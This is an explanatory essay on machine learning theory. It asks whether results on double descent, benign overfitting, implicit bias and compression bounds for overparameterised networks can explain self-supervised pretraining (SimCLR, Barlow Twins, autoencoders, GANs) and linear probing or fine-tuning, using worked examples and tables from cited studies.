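# Can the generalisation theory of overparameterised neural networks explain self-supervised learning and fine-tuning?

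## What is self-supervised learning, and what about it needs explaining?

Self-supervised learning is a way of training neural networks on unlabelled data, using tasks made from the data itself. For example, a language model predicts a missing word from its neighbours, and an image model fills in a hidden patch of a photograph or identifies which two crops come from the same picture. Engineers use these tasks mainly for the internal features the network learns, because the same features can be reused to identify species, estimate depth or outline objects, often with few labelled examples.

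Practitioners call the unlabelled stage pretraining and the later, labelled job the downstream task. The networks are nearly always overparameterised, meaning they have enough parameters to fit their training data exactly, even with random labels. Such networks often do well on new data, although classical statistics suggests they should do badly. Over the past decade theorists have explained much of this, mostly for networks that learn from labels. Self-supervised learning is harder to explain because the task changes between training and the final test, and engineers discard part of the network in between.

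### One pipeline from start to finish

SimCLR is a method for images that shows all the steps in a simple form. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, built it mostly from existing parts. They pretrained it on ImageNet, about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, without using the class labels.

Training runs through the photographs in batches of N, by default 4,096. The program makes two altered copies of each photograph, called views, by cropping it at random, resizing the crop, distorting the colours and blurring, so a batch yields 2N views. The encoder f, here a standard image network called ResNet-50 with about 24 million parameters, turns each view into a representation h, a vector of 2,048 numbers. Two further layers, the projection head g, turn h into a shorter vector z = g(h) of 128 numbers, and only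 z enters the loss.

Write sim(u, v) for the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For views i and j of the same photograph, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where k runs over all 2N views in the batch except i. The fraction is the probability of choosing the right partner j from 2N − 1 candidates, if each candidate's chance is proportional to the exponential of its similarity divided by τ. With the default batch there are 8,191 candidates and 8,190 of them are wrong. Training adjusts f and g together to lower the average of this loss over all matching pairs, which draws views of one photograph together and drives views of different photographs apart. Researchers call a loss that does this contrastive.

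The temperature τ, a positive number, sets how much differences in similarity count. Suppose two wrong candidates have similarities of 0.9 and 0.5. At τ = 1, the closer one weighs about 1.5 times as much in the sum (e^0.4). At τ = 0.1, it weighs about 55 times as much (e^4), so nearly all of the penalty comes from the wrong candidates that are easiest to confuse with the right one.

People put their own knowledge into the training by choosing the alterations. When Chen and colleagues tried each alteration alone, the network learned a poor representation even though it could match views almost perfectly. They conjecture that cropping alone fails because crops of one photograph have a similar mix of colours, and a histogram of colours is enough to tell most photographs apart. Distorting the colours stops the network from relying on this shortcut, and cropping combined with colour distortion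 stood out among the pairs they tested.

After pretraining, the engineer discards g and keeps the encoder f. A linear classifier does over ten percentage points better on f's output h than on g's output z, even though the loss was computed on z. This gap needs a section of its own. The engineer can then use the encoder in two ways. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled examples while the encoder stays frozen. Fine-tuning continues to train the encoder's weights on the labelled task.

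A probe on SimCLR's ResNet-50 reached 69.3% on ImageNet. A probe on a version four times as wide, with 375 million parameters, reached 76.5%, matching an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on all the labels. Fine-tuning helped most when labels were scarce. With 1% of the labels, about 13 photographs per class, the fine-tuned ResNet-50 had the right class among its top five guesses 75.5% of the time, compared with 48.4% for the same architecture without pretraining.

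The probe and fine-tuning can give very different results for the same encoder. Chen and colleagues ran both on twelve other image datasets, using the wide network. On Cars, where the classes are makes and models of car, the probe scored 60.0% and fine-tuning 92.1%. But a network trained from random weights reached 91.3%, so pretraining added less than a point to the fine-tuned score. On Caltech-101, a set of everyday objects, the probe scored 93.9%, fine-tuning 94.1% and the network trained from random weights 72.5%, so the frozen representation already held nearly everything the task required. A high fine-tuned score on its own is therefore weak evidence that the encoder learned anything useful in pretraining.

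### Other pretraining losses

Reconstruction is the older idea. An autoencoder pairs an encoder f with a decoder g and minimises the squared error ‖x − g(f(x))‖² between an input and its reconstruction, usually through a bottleneck too narrow to copy the input. A denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted input and is trained to reconstruct the clean one. A masked autoencoder is a denoising autoencoder in which the corruption deletes part of the input, such as words from a sentence or patches from an image. The decoder is discarded after pretraining, like SimCLR's projection head.

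Non-contrastive losses match views without pushing different photographs apart, and so they need some other protection against collapse, the useless solution in which the network gives every input the same output. Barlow Twins uses correlations. Let C_jl be the correlation, across a batch, between output coordinate j for one view and coordinate l for the other. The loss is

$$\sum_j (1 - C_{jj})^2 + \lambda \sum_{j \neq l} C_{jl}^2$$

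with λ a positive weight. The left-hand sum rewards agreement between views, and the right-hand sum keeps the coordinates from duplicating one another. VICReg (variance-invariance-covariance regularisation) works with separate penalties for distance between the two views' outputs, for coordinates that hardly vary and for coordinates that vary together.

### Three things that "generalisation" can mean

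Saying that a pretrained model generalises can mean any of three things. The first is that the pretraining loss stays low on new unlabelled data from the same source. The second is that the probe is about as accurate on new examples as on the labelled examples it was trained on. The difference between those two accuracies is the generalisation gap. The third is that the representation transfers, meaning that it suits a task that played no part in pretraining. If the representation does not suit the task, training the probe on more labels cannot fix that.

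In their survey *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data*, Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025) treat the pretraining loss and the downstream predictor as separate problems, and point out that even the pretraining loss is awkward to define. The Barlow Twins loss, for example, is computed over a whole batch. A simplified form of it, applied to one new pair of views with k output coordinates, is always at least k − 2, however good the network is, because a single pair cannot produce a correlation matrix close to the identity. Theorists therefore have to choose a different population loss before they can ask whether the network generalises.

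An example from the same survey shows that the claims are distinct. Points in the plane come from two equally common classes, which form bell-shaped clouds centred at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), each with variance 1 horizontally and 3 vertically. Over the two classes together, the horizontal coordinate has variance 2 (1 within each class, plus 1 from the distance between the centres), while the vertical coordinate has variance 3. A linear autoencoder that can keep only one number per point therefore reconstructs the points best by keeping the vertical coordinate and discarding the horizontal one.

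With plenty of data, this encoder does as well on new points as any linear encoder of its size, so its pretraining generalises. A probe on its output also has almost no generalisation gap, because it is right about half the time on both training examples and new ones, which is no better than guessing. The encoder keeps only the vertical coordinate, which has the same distribution in both classes and so contains no information about them. A threshold on the discarded horizontal coordinate would have been right 84% of the time. The same encoder would have been perfect if the task had been to tell high points from low ones.

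The reverse also happens. A representation of 2,048 numbers may contain exactly what a task needs, and a probe with a hundred labelled examples can still go wrong, because a linear function of that many numbers can typically fit a hundred labels whatever they are. Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, give a bound that keeps the two troubles apart. They consider two equally common classes and a representation of r coordinates, rescaled to be uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1. Let Y be the class, coded as +1 or −1, and let η(x) be the expected value of Y given the input x. Their quantity B, between 0 and 1, is the mean square of the part of η that a linear function of the representation can express. For a classifier that sees m labelled examples per class and assigns each new input to the nearest class average, the expected error is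 at most

$$(1 - B) + \frac{r - B}{m} + \frac{1 - B}{1 - B + 2mB}$$

More labels shrink the last two terms but do not change 1 − B. In the example of the two clouds, B is 0, so that term stays at 1. The bound is too loose to predict the error rate. With 128 coordinates and ten examples per class, the middle term alone is above 12, and an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound is useful for showing which part of the error more labels could reduce.

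The split also occurs in real networks. Chen and colleagues varied the temperature in SimCLR, and in two runs they also stopped rescaling z to unit length, so similarity became a plain dot product.

| z rescaled to unit length | Temperature | Accuracy at matching views | Linear probe on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1 | 59.1% | 58.0% |
| yes | 0.5 | 68.2% | 60.7% |
| yes | 0.1 | 87.8% | 64.4% |
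| yes | 0.05 | 90.5% | 59.7% |
| no | 10 | 91.7% | 57.2% |
| no | 100 | 92.1% | 57.0% |

Of the six networks in the table, the one that is best at matching has the worst representation. The quality of a representation therefore can't be judged by how well the network performs the pretraining task. But the networks were trained with different losses, so the table does not show that training further on any one loss would make the representation worse.

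### The puzzle, and why people disagree about it

This matters mainly because self-supervised learning works well. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, pretrained an encoder with 7 billion parameters on images alone, and a linear probe on the frozen encoder scored 88.4% on ImageNet. The previous model in the series, DINOv2, scored 87.3%. SigLIP 2 and PEcore, two encoders trained on images paired with text, scored 89.1% and 89.3%. On iNaturalist 2021, a large test of telling plant and animal species apart, DINOv3 scored 89.8% and PEcore scored 87.0%.

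The best encoder still depends on the task. LingBot-Vision, a model with about 1.1 billion parameters from *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026), learns partly by predicting object boundaries. With a single linear layer on top, it estimates depth in indoor scenes with an error of 0.296, against 0.309 for the much larger DINOv3. On ImageNet it is less accurate than DINOv3, with 86.32% against 87.87%, in a comparison that used smaller images than the DINOv3 team used.

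The downstream scores are better evidence of how these models handle new labels than of how they handle new domains, because pretraining left out the benchmarks' labels but included similar images. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how the makers of DINOv2 used the training sets of ImageNet and several other standard benchmarks as seed datasets, gathering web images that resembled them, and then removed near-duplicates of the test images. The DINOv3 team mixed ImageNet photographs, without their labels, into the pretraining data. The list of seed datasets for DINOv3 is unpublished, and no removal of duplicates is documented. LingBot-Vision's seed datasets include the depth dataset on which it leads.

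Even allowing for that, the success is surprising. SimCLR's loss doesn't use class labels, and it partly works against grouping photographs by class. In a batch of 4,096 photographs from 1,000 classes, each photograph has on average about four others of its own class, and the loss pushes its representation away from all of theirs. Agreement between views also doesn't determine which tasks the representation will be useful for. Luthra and colleagues give the example of face photographs with altered colours, where the representation might preserve whether the person is smiling but lose their hair colour.

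Researchers disagree about which part of self-supervised learning makes it work. Some accounts start from the information that two views share. Others start from the geometry that the loss favours, with matching views close together and everything else spread out. Still others start from the hidden causes behind the data and the way the alterations connect one image to another. Researchers have also studied the course of training and the projection head. Chen and colleagues already doubted the shared-information account in 2020, remarking that the specific form of the loss might be what mattered. These accounts could all be partly right, but they make different predictions about the effect of changing the network while keeping the alterations and the loss the same.

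Esser and colleagues find little help for explaining self-supervised learning in the theory of overparameterised networks, which includes results such as double descent, where test error falls, peaks and then falls again as a model grows. They write that the most recent advances on generalisation in large pretrained models "mainly focus on supervised settings", and leave open both what networks learn without labels and what anyone can guarantee about downstream predictions. Some theory does exist for learning without labels. Their survey includes theorems on denoising autoencoders, on very wide networks under the Barlow Twins loss, and on the link between SimCLR's loss and a classifier's error. They also say that they dwell on their own contributions, so the survey is not a neutral account of the field. More recently, *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) analyses pretraining and linear probing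 together in high dimensions, and cites earlier theories of transfer in deep linear networks and of how pretraining affects fine-tuning.

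## What does the theory of overparameterised networks explain when there are labels?

Much of the theory responds to one experiment on networks that learn from labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained ordinary image networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then trained them again after replacing every label with a random one. Random labels have no connection to the pictures, so a network can only memorise them. Both runs used the same architecture, optimiser and optimiser settings. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million parameters for 50,000 training images, reached 100% accuracy on the training images both times. On new images, it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, no better than guessing, after training on the random ones. On ImageNet,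 a network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes without being retuned for the task.

Classical statistics guarantees good predictions by limiting the set of functions that a model can represent. A typical bound puts the test error at no more than the training error plus a penalty, and the penalty grows with the flexibility of the set. One measure of flexibility, Rademacher complexity, closely resembles the random-label experiment. Toss a coin to give each of n inputs a label σ_i of +1 or −1, and see how well the best function h in the set H can match the result:

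$$\mathfrak{R}_n(H) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma \left[ \sup_{h \in H} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i h(x_i) \right]$$

If every h outputs +1 or −1, this average is 1 when H can match any labels, and near 0 when H can do little better than chance. In the usual bound for two classes, the penalty is this average plus a small allowance for unlucky sampling. A network that can fit any random labels therefore has a penalty of about 1, which makes the bound vacuous because an error rate can never exceed 1.

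Every bound whose penalty depends only on the set of functions and the number of examples has this problem, because the penalty is the same for any labels. In the run with random labels, the test error exceeded the training error by 90 percentage points, so a valid penalty must be at least 0.9. With the true labels, the same penalty guarantees only that the error stays below about 90%, the error rate of random guessing among ten classes.

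Restricting the bounds to the part of H that training reaches doesn't help, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. The same training procedure also reached functions that fit random labels, so even that part is too flexible. Deliberate restraints on the network don't account for the result either. When Zhang and colleagues switched off random cropping and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), Inception's test accuracy fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%.

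### Double descent in least squares

Many methods show double descent as the model grows, with test error peaking near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can just fit the training data exactly. This happens even in linear regression, for which Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) derived the whole curve in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*.

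Take n examples with p inputs each. The inputs are isotropic, which here means independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the label is a weighted sum of them plus noise. Let s be the variance of the noise, r the sum of the squared true weights, and g = p/n the number of parameters per example. Below g = 1, least squares has a single solution. Above g = 1 infinitely many sets of weights fit the labels exactly, and the rule is to take the one with the smallest sum of squares, known as the minimum-norm solution. The excess risk is the mean squared distance, on new inputs, between the prediction and the noiseless value. As n and p grow with g held fixed, it approaches

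$$\frac{s\,g}{1-g} \;\; (g<1), \qquad r\left(1-\frac{1}{g}\right) + \frac{s}{g-1} \;\; (g>1)$$

The table shows this calculation for s = 1 and r = 5. A model that always predicts zero would have an excess risk of 5.

| Parameters per example (g) | Error from missed signal | Error from noise | Excess risk | Sum of squared fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 14.00 |
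| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10.00 | 10.45 | 14.55 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 0.11 | 4.61 | 0.61 |

Near the threshold, the model has barely enough parameters to fit every noisy label, and it can do so only with very large weights. Adding inputs spreads the fit over more weights, so the weights shrink and the noise causes less error. But n examples give information about the true weights in only n of p directions, so the fit misses a growing share of the signal as p increases, reaching 90% at g = 10.

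In this example, the risk in the second descent never falls below that of the small model. Above the threshold, the lowest risk is 3.47, at g ≈ 1.81, and any model with fewer than about 0.78 parameters per example has a lower risk. This is because the small model's inputs carry the entire signal however small p is, whereas a small neural network usually cannot express the function it has to learn.

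Hastie and colleagues also studied settings in which larger models do predict better. In one, the label depends partly on inputs that the model leaves out. Adding inputs recovers some of the missing signal, so the lowest risk can lie beyond the threshold. In another, the inputs are many noisy readings of a few hidden causes. Each extra input gives more information about the causes, and for natural settings the risk keeps falling as g grows without limit. With isotropic inputs, a well-chosen penalty on the size of the weights always beats the minimum-norm solution, which fits the training data exactly, but with hidden causes and very many inputs the best penalty shrinks to zero. Double descent can therefore occur whether large models are better or worse than small ones, which depends on how the signal is distributed in the data.

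### When fitting the noise does no harm

A second descent also does not settle how well a model that fits noisy labels exactly can generalise. Statisticians call overfitting benign if the model reproduces every wrong label but its excess risk still goes to zero as the amount of data grows. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) established when this happens for the minimum-norm solution.

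The answer depends mainly on the covariance of the inputs, that is, on how much they vary in each direction. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances along the principal directions. Two "effective ranks" measure how many directions remain after the first k:

$$d_k = \frac{\lambda_{k+1} + \lambda_{k+2} + \cdots}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad D_k = \frac{(\lambda_{k+1} + \lambda_{k+2} + \cdots)^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2 + \lambda_{k+2}^2 + \cdots}$$

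Both equal the plain number of remaining directions if these have equal variances, and both are smaller if a few directions dominate. Let k* be the smallest k for which d_k is at least some fixed multiple of n. Then the excess risk caused by noise is, up to constant factors,

$$s\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{D_{k^*}}\right)$$

The term k*/n is the ordinary error from estimating k* weights from n examples. The term n/D_{k*} is the error from the noise that the fit absorbs into the remaining, weaker directions, and it is small when there are effectively many more of these directions than examples. The theorem also requires d₀ to be small compared with n, so that the fit preserves the signal.

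Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 10 directions with variance 1 and 100,000 directions with variance 0.0001. Then k* is 10, both terms are 0.01, and d₀ is 20. These values are well inside the benign range, although they give only the scale because the constants are unspecified.

This works because vectors with very many coordinates tend to be almost perpendicular to one another. The training examples are almost perpendicular along the 100,000 weak directions, so the fit can make the small correction that one noisy label requires without disturbing its predictions for the other examples. A new input is almost perpendicular to all these corrections, so they barely change the prediction for it. But if the weak directions have too much variance in total, the fit puts the signal there as well, where it also barely affects predictions for new inputs. This happens in the table at g = 10, where the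 noise adds only 0.11 to the risk but the fit loses 4.5 of the signal's 5.

Such covariances are rare in infinitely many dimensions. If λ_k = k^{−α} / (ln(k + 1))^β, overfitting is benign only for α = 1 and β > 1, where the variances fall just fast enough to have a finite sum. Such covariances are much more common when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. Even when the variances fall off exponentially, adding a small, but not too small, amount of equal noise in all directions makes overfitting benign.

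*Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik, 2025) later proved that linear classifiers can overfit benignly when some training labels are wrong, under much weaker assumptions about the inputs than earlier proofs required. However, *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that if the fit minimises the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of the sum of their squares, the result can be very different for Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs.

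Exact fits can also be mediocre. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example has no training error, but with plentiful noisy data its test error settles at about twice the lowest possible rate, which theorists call tempered overfitting. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) gives a linear example without label noise in which fitting the training data is a mistake. One useful direction has variance 100, and 50,000 useless directions each have variance 1. With 500 examples, the minimum-norm exact fit reaches a test error of 0.25, where always predicting zero would give an error of 1. Another linear combination of training examples reaches the same error with about 15 examples, but its predictions on those examples are roughly 26 times too large. An exact fit is therefore sometimes harmless and sometimes harmful, and does not by itself make predictions good.

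### How training picks one solution

The calculations above assume the minimum-norm solution, which gradient descent finds even though engineers do not specify it. If the weights start at zero, each step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to them, so the weights stay in the span of those inputs. The only exact fit in that span is the one with the smallest norm. Theorists call a training algorithm's built-in tendency towards certain solutions its implicit bias.

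Hashimoto and colleagues quote a similar result for classification, a 2018 theorem by Daniel Soudry and co-workers about linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss. If a plane can separate the two classes, the direction of the weights converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

These theorems are about linear models, and it is uncertain how much they explain about networks. None of the results in the review *Deep learning* (2021) shows any benefit from adding layers. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, doubts that the optimiser's bias plays a major role. He cites an experiment in which plain gradient descent on the full dataset did nearly as well as training on the usual random batches. In another, researchers drew weights at random until they found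 a set with low training loss, and the resulting networks predicted about as well as networks trained in the normal way. If he is right, much of the preference for good solutions comes from the architecture, because among the weights that fit the data, those that predict well vastly outnumber those that predict badly. Implicit bias would then be only one part of a network's inductive bias, which covers everything that favours some functions over others.

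### Lazy and rich training

There is one regime in which the linear results do carry over to networks. Let f(x; θ) be the output of a network with weights θ, starting from random weights θ₀. If training changes the weights only by a small amount β, then

$$f(x; \theta_0 + \beta) \approx f(x; \theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x; \theta_0) \cdot \beta$$

The right-hand side is still a complicated function of x, but it is linear in β. If the initial output is zero, training is simply linear regression with the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) as the list of inputs. Gradient descent on the squared error then finds the minimum-norm solution, whose prediction for a new x is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. The similarity of x and x′ is

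$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x; \theta_0) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x'; \theta_0)$$

The neural tangent kernel (NTK), written K, measures the similarity between inputs. In a very wide network with suitable initial weights, each weight moves so little during training that K stays almost fixed. Theorists call this the lazy regime. In the rich regime, the weights move far enough to change K, so the network learns its own measure of similarity.

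A model with two weights illustrates the difference. Let f(x) = (aw − a₀w₀)x, which starts at zero, and train it to output x. Its kernel is K(x, x′) = (a² + w²)xx′. If a and w both start at 10, training raises them to about 10.05, and a² + w² goes from 200 to 202. If both start at 0.1, training raises them to about 1.005, and a² + w² goes from 0.02 to 2.02, a factor of 101. The learned function is the same in both cases, but the kernel barely changes in the first. In a real network, which has many features, rich training can strengthen the useful ones relative to the rest.

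The lazy regime gives the most exact results available for networks, but with two large gaps. Bartlett and colleagues note that the NTK has the slowly falling variances that benign overfitting requires, in a space of very high but finite dimension. But their theorem applies only to inputs built from independent components, which the NTK's gradients are not. Esser and colleagues also report that the lazy approximation is inaccurate for feedforward networks of finite width and for transformers. They add that more precise analyses of feature learning exist only for specialised supervised problems, such as separating clouds of Gaussian points.

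The second gap is more serious for a theory of pretraining, because engineers reuse an encoder for the features it has learned, and the hidden features of a lazy network barely change during training. Hastie and colleagues, whose models take the features as given, warn that learning the features could significantly change how an exact fit behaves.

### Does any of this need a new theory?

Wilson argues that double descent and benign overfitting occur in many kinds of model and that decades-old tools explain them. He traces double descent back to at least 1989. To illustrate benign overfitting, he uses a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that rises with the power of x. The polynomial can fit pure noise exactly, but when the data follow a simple curve, it relies on the low powers and predicts well. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, meaning that the model can represent almost anything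 but is biased towards simple solutions among those that fit. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical model with no layers of learned features, also reproduces the result of the noisy-label experiment on CIFAR-10.

The formal side of the argument is a bound that allows for such preferences. Before seeing the data, assign every possible function h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

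$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

The bound depends on the weight P(h) of the function h that training found, not on the size of the whole set of functions. If shorter descriptions get larger weights, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly C ln 2 for a trained network that compresses to C bits. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this from one function to a probability distribution over functions, and replace ln(1/P(h)) with a measure of how far that distribution is from P.

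A rough calculation shows how this bound handles the random-label experiment. With 50,000 images, a network that makes no training errors and compresses to 4,000 bits has a guaranteed error of at most about 17%. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes must encode those labels, which takes about 166,000 bits. Its bound is therefore above 100%, as it should be for random labels. Unlike Rademacher complexity, which gives both networks the same penalty, this bound distinguishes them. It can also be fairly tight in practice. Wilson cites work by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues that bounds the error of one network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10 at 16.6%, with 95% confidence. Some of these bounds even tighten as networks grow, because larger networks can be more compressible after training.

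Even the older approach of bounding the error of a whole set of functions at once can be made to work in the linear case. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) recovers benign overfitting by applying this approach only to functions whose norm is about as small as that of the minimum-norm solution.

Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the appeal to simplicity is incomplete. Classical theorems connect good predictions to the simplicity of a set of functions, whereas the newer accounts rely on the simplicity of a single function, and how simple a single function is depends on the language used to describe it. A compression bound is tight only if the functions that fit the data have short descriptions under the chosen P, which is an assumption about the data. The least-squares table supports their general point. The sum of squared weights is by far the smallest at g = 10, but the predictions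 there are worse than at g = 2 and hardly better than always predicting zero.

The objection has less force against the bound itself. Once a network has few training errors and a short description, the guarantee holds for any source of independent examples, simple or not. But the bound does not explain why training on real photographs produces such networks. *Position* (2025), a position paper on the fragility of generalisation measures, reports experiments in which the complexity measure in the bounds by Lotfi and colleagues stays almost flat as the training set grows. The guarantee therefore improves mainly because n is in the denominator, not because the measure tracks how the learning problem changes. Wilson convincingly answers the claim that no existing theory can tell learning from memorising. His account of where the compressible solutions come from is weaker, and he calls it an open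 question why larger networks favour them.

Wilson does list representation learning among the things that set neural networks apart, and this exception matters a great deal for self-supervised learning. Most other models combine fixed features, while a network learns its features from the data, so its representations of two photographs of faces turned at the same angle can be close together even if their pixels are very different. He adds that it isn't entirely clear why networks are so efficient at this.

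### What the results assume

All of these results apply to settings where every training example has a label, whether true, noisy or random. They concern how well the model predicts the labels, or the noiseless values behind them, on new examples.

They also assume a loss that measures error on that target. The regression theorems use squared error, the results for linear classifiers use logistic loss, and Wilson's bound allows any bounded loss that is an average over independent examples. SimCLR's loss is not such an average, because the loss for one photograph depends on all the others in its batch.

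Finally, the test data come from the same source as the training data. Ranade and Sahai's hand-built training set is a small exception, and Wilson mentions bounds, again based on compressed size, for networks transferred from one problem to another. The theory comes closer to covering language models, since the next word can serve as a label, and Wilson cites meaningful bounds for them too. But those bounds are for predicting more text from the same source. When an engineer pretrains an encoder on unlabelled photographs and then probes it for makes of car, the target, the loss and often the source of the images all change.

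## Where does double descent appear in a self-supervised pipeline?

As the network in a self-supervised pipeline grows, double descent could produce a peak in the pretraining loss on new unlabelled data and another in the error of a linear probe on the downstream task. Experimenters have found the pretraining peak in some autoencoders and image generators but not in others. In an exact theory of a simple linear pipeline, the probe's error peaks when the representation has as many coordinates as there are labelled examples.

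Differences in what the model has to fit explain much of the mixed evidence. In least squares, every training example has a fixed, noisy target, and near the interpolation threshold the model can fit all the targets only with very large weights. Many pretraining losses have no such targets, or have targets that a model can fit with small weights.

### What an exact fit means without labels

With labels, a model with D outputs has to meet D conditions per example, so the threshold for fitting n examples is about nD parameters. Lupidi, Gideoni and Jayalath (2023), in *Does Double Descent Occur in Self-Supervised Learning?*, point out that for an autoencoder it is unclear which layer to count as the output. With 5,000 examples, the threshold is about 250,000 parameters if the output is a reconstruction with 50 coordinates, but about 100,000 if it is a bottleneck with 20.

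An autoencoder can also fit its data exactly without memorising anything. If every layer is at least as wide as the input, the network can copy the input. Two linear layers of 50 × 50 weights can copy any number of 50-coordinate examples exactly, including new ones.

Linear models allow a cleaner definition of an exact fit. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the k perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, and describes each point by its coordinates along them. It gives the same reconstructions as the best linear autoencoder with a bottleneck of k. In *Subspace Fitting Meets Regression*, Dar, Mayer and colleagues (2020) call the fit exact when every training point lies inside the k-dimensional subspace. If there are n training points and each has more than n coordinates, this happens once k reaches n, because n points span at most n dimensions.

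A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to turn random numbers into realistic data, in competition with a second network trained to tell real examples from generated ones. Here an exact fit means that the distribution of generated examples equals the distribution of the training data. In *Double Descent and Other Interpolation Phenomena in GANs*, Luzi, Dar and Baraniuk (2021) prove that all exact fits have the same test error, because they all produce the same distribution, and test error is its distance from the true one. Implicit bias therefore can't improve test error by favouring one exact fit over another, as it can in least squares. The theorem covers any model that minimises a distance between its own distribution and a fixed one.

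SimCLR's loss cannot reach zero, because the wrong candidates always add something to the denominator. Even with unlimited output coordinates, about the best arrangement is for both views of each photograph to have the same output and for outputs for different photographs to be perpendicular. With 8,190 wrong candidates, the loss is then about 0.32 at a temperature of 0.1 and about 7.0 at 0.5. An exact fit would have to mean reaching the lowest loss that any outputs allow, and it is not obvious how many parameters that takes.

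### In linear models, the peak arrives with the labels

Dar and colleagues built a family of problems that runs from PCA to regression. They generate each data point by using a linear map to turn a few hidden numbers into many coordinates, then adding noise. At the PCA end, training uses only the points, and the model must consist of perpendicular unit vectors. At the regression end, training also uses the hidden numbers behind each point, and the model can be any linear map from the points to those numbers. Model size is the number of coordinates the model can use.

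In PCA, the error in reconstructing new points fell steadily as the program kept more directions, and also as it used more coordinates. Dar and colleagues proved the result for directions and checked the result for coordinates by simulation, with 70 examples of 128 coordinates. In regression, with 32 examples of 64 coordinates and 20 hidden numbers, the error peaked at 31 coordinates. (The threshold is one below the number of examples because they first subtracted the average.)

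The peak emerged gradually as the hidden numbers, which served as labels, were revealed for none of the 32 examples, then four, then eight and so on up to all of them. But revealing all of them produced no peak in the error when the program still had to use perpendicular directions of unit length. Under that constraint, it could not fit the examples exactly even with more coordinates than examples. Directions of unit length rule out the very large weights that cause the peak in least squares.

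Luzi and colleagues found much the same in linear GANs, where the best generator amounts to PCA. Without labels, the test error was lowest when the generator took about as many random inputs as the data had hidden numbers. It rose as the generator began to learn the noise and went flat once the number of inputs reached the number of examples. (Dar and colleagues saw no such rise because they measured reconstruction, which extra directions can only improve, while Luzi and colleagues measured the distance from the noise-free distribution.)

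They then assigned random vectors to training examples and required the generator to turn each vector into its example. Although the assignments were arbitrary, the error now showed double descent, and in some cases triple descent. So the peak doesn't require meaningful labels. It seems to depend on each example having a fixed partner that the model has to match.

### In autoencoders, the peak depends on the noise

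Lupidi and colleagues looked for a double descent peak in the test loss of nonlinear autoencoders and found none. They generated each of their 5,000 training examples by mapping 20 latent variables linearly to 50 coordinates and adding noise. The signal was about 100 times as strong as the noise in mean square. The encoder and decoder each had one hidden layer. The test loss kept falling as they widened the hidden layers, but followed the classical U shape as they widened the bottleneck. The networks were large enough to cross the interpolation threshold, since the training loss became very small over much of the range of widths.

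Lupidi and colleagues trained a linear autoencoder with 29,445 parameters on datasets ranging from 8 examples to 1.1 million and again saw no peak. They took these results as evidence that double descent does not occur in self-supervised learning.

A year later, Rahimi, Refael and colleagues found both double and triple descent (*Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders*, 2024). Their synthetic data also had 5,000 examples, 50 coordinates and 20 hidden numbers, and their networks had the same simple design. The main differences were in the noise and the test data.

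| | Lupidi and colleagues | Rahimi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples with noise | all | varied, with a clear peak at 90% |
| Strength of the noise (mean square) | 1/100 of the signal | about 32 times the signal |
| Test examples | noisy | clean |
| Bottleneck | varied over a wide range | narrower than the input |
| Peak in the test loss | no | yes |

The two results are compatible, because Rahimi and colleagues also saw no double descent when the noise was mild, either because at most 20% of the training examples were noisy or because signal and noise were equally strong. Lupidi and colleagues used even weaker noise. Rahimi and colleagues suggest that medium-sized networks use their capacity to reproduce the noise in particular training examples, while larger ones can fit that noise and still recover the signal.

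The peak and the second descent appeared only when the hidden layers were wider than the bottleneck, and widening the bottleneck moved the peak. Rahimi and colleagues left out networks with a bottleneck wider than the input, since these can learn to copy the input.

A difference between training and test data can have a similar effect to noise. When the test examples came from a slightly different linear map, the test loss fell smoothly as the networks grew, but larger differences produced a bump in the loss. The test loss also showed double descent, and triple descent for one test set, when networks were trained on gene activity in single cells from one laboratory dataset and tested on cells from others. The largest networks reconstructed the unfamiliar cells best.

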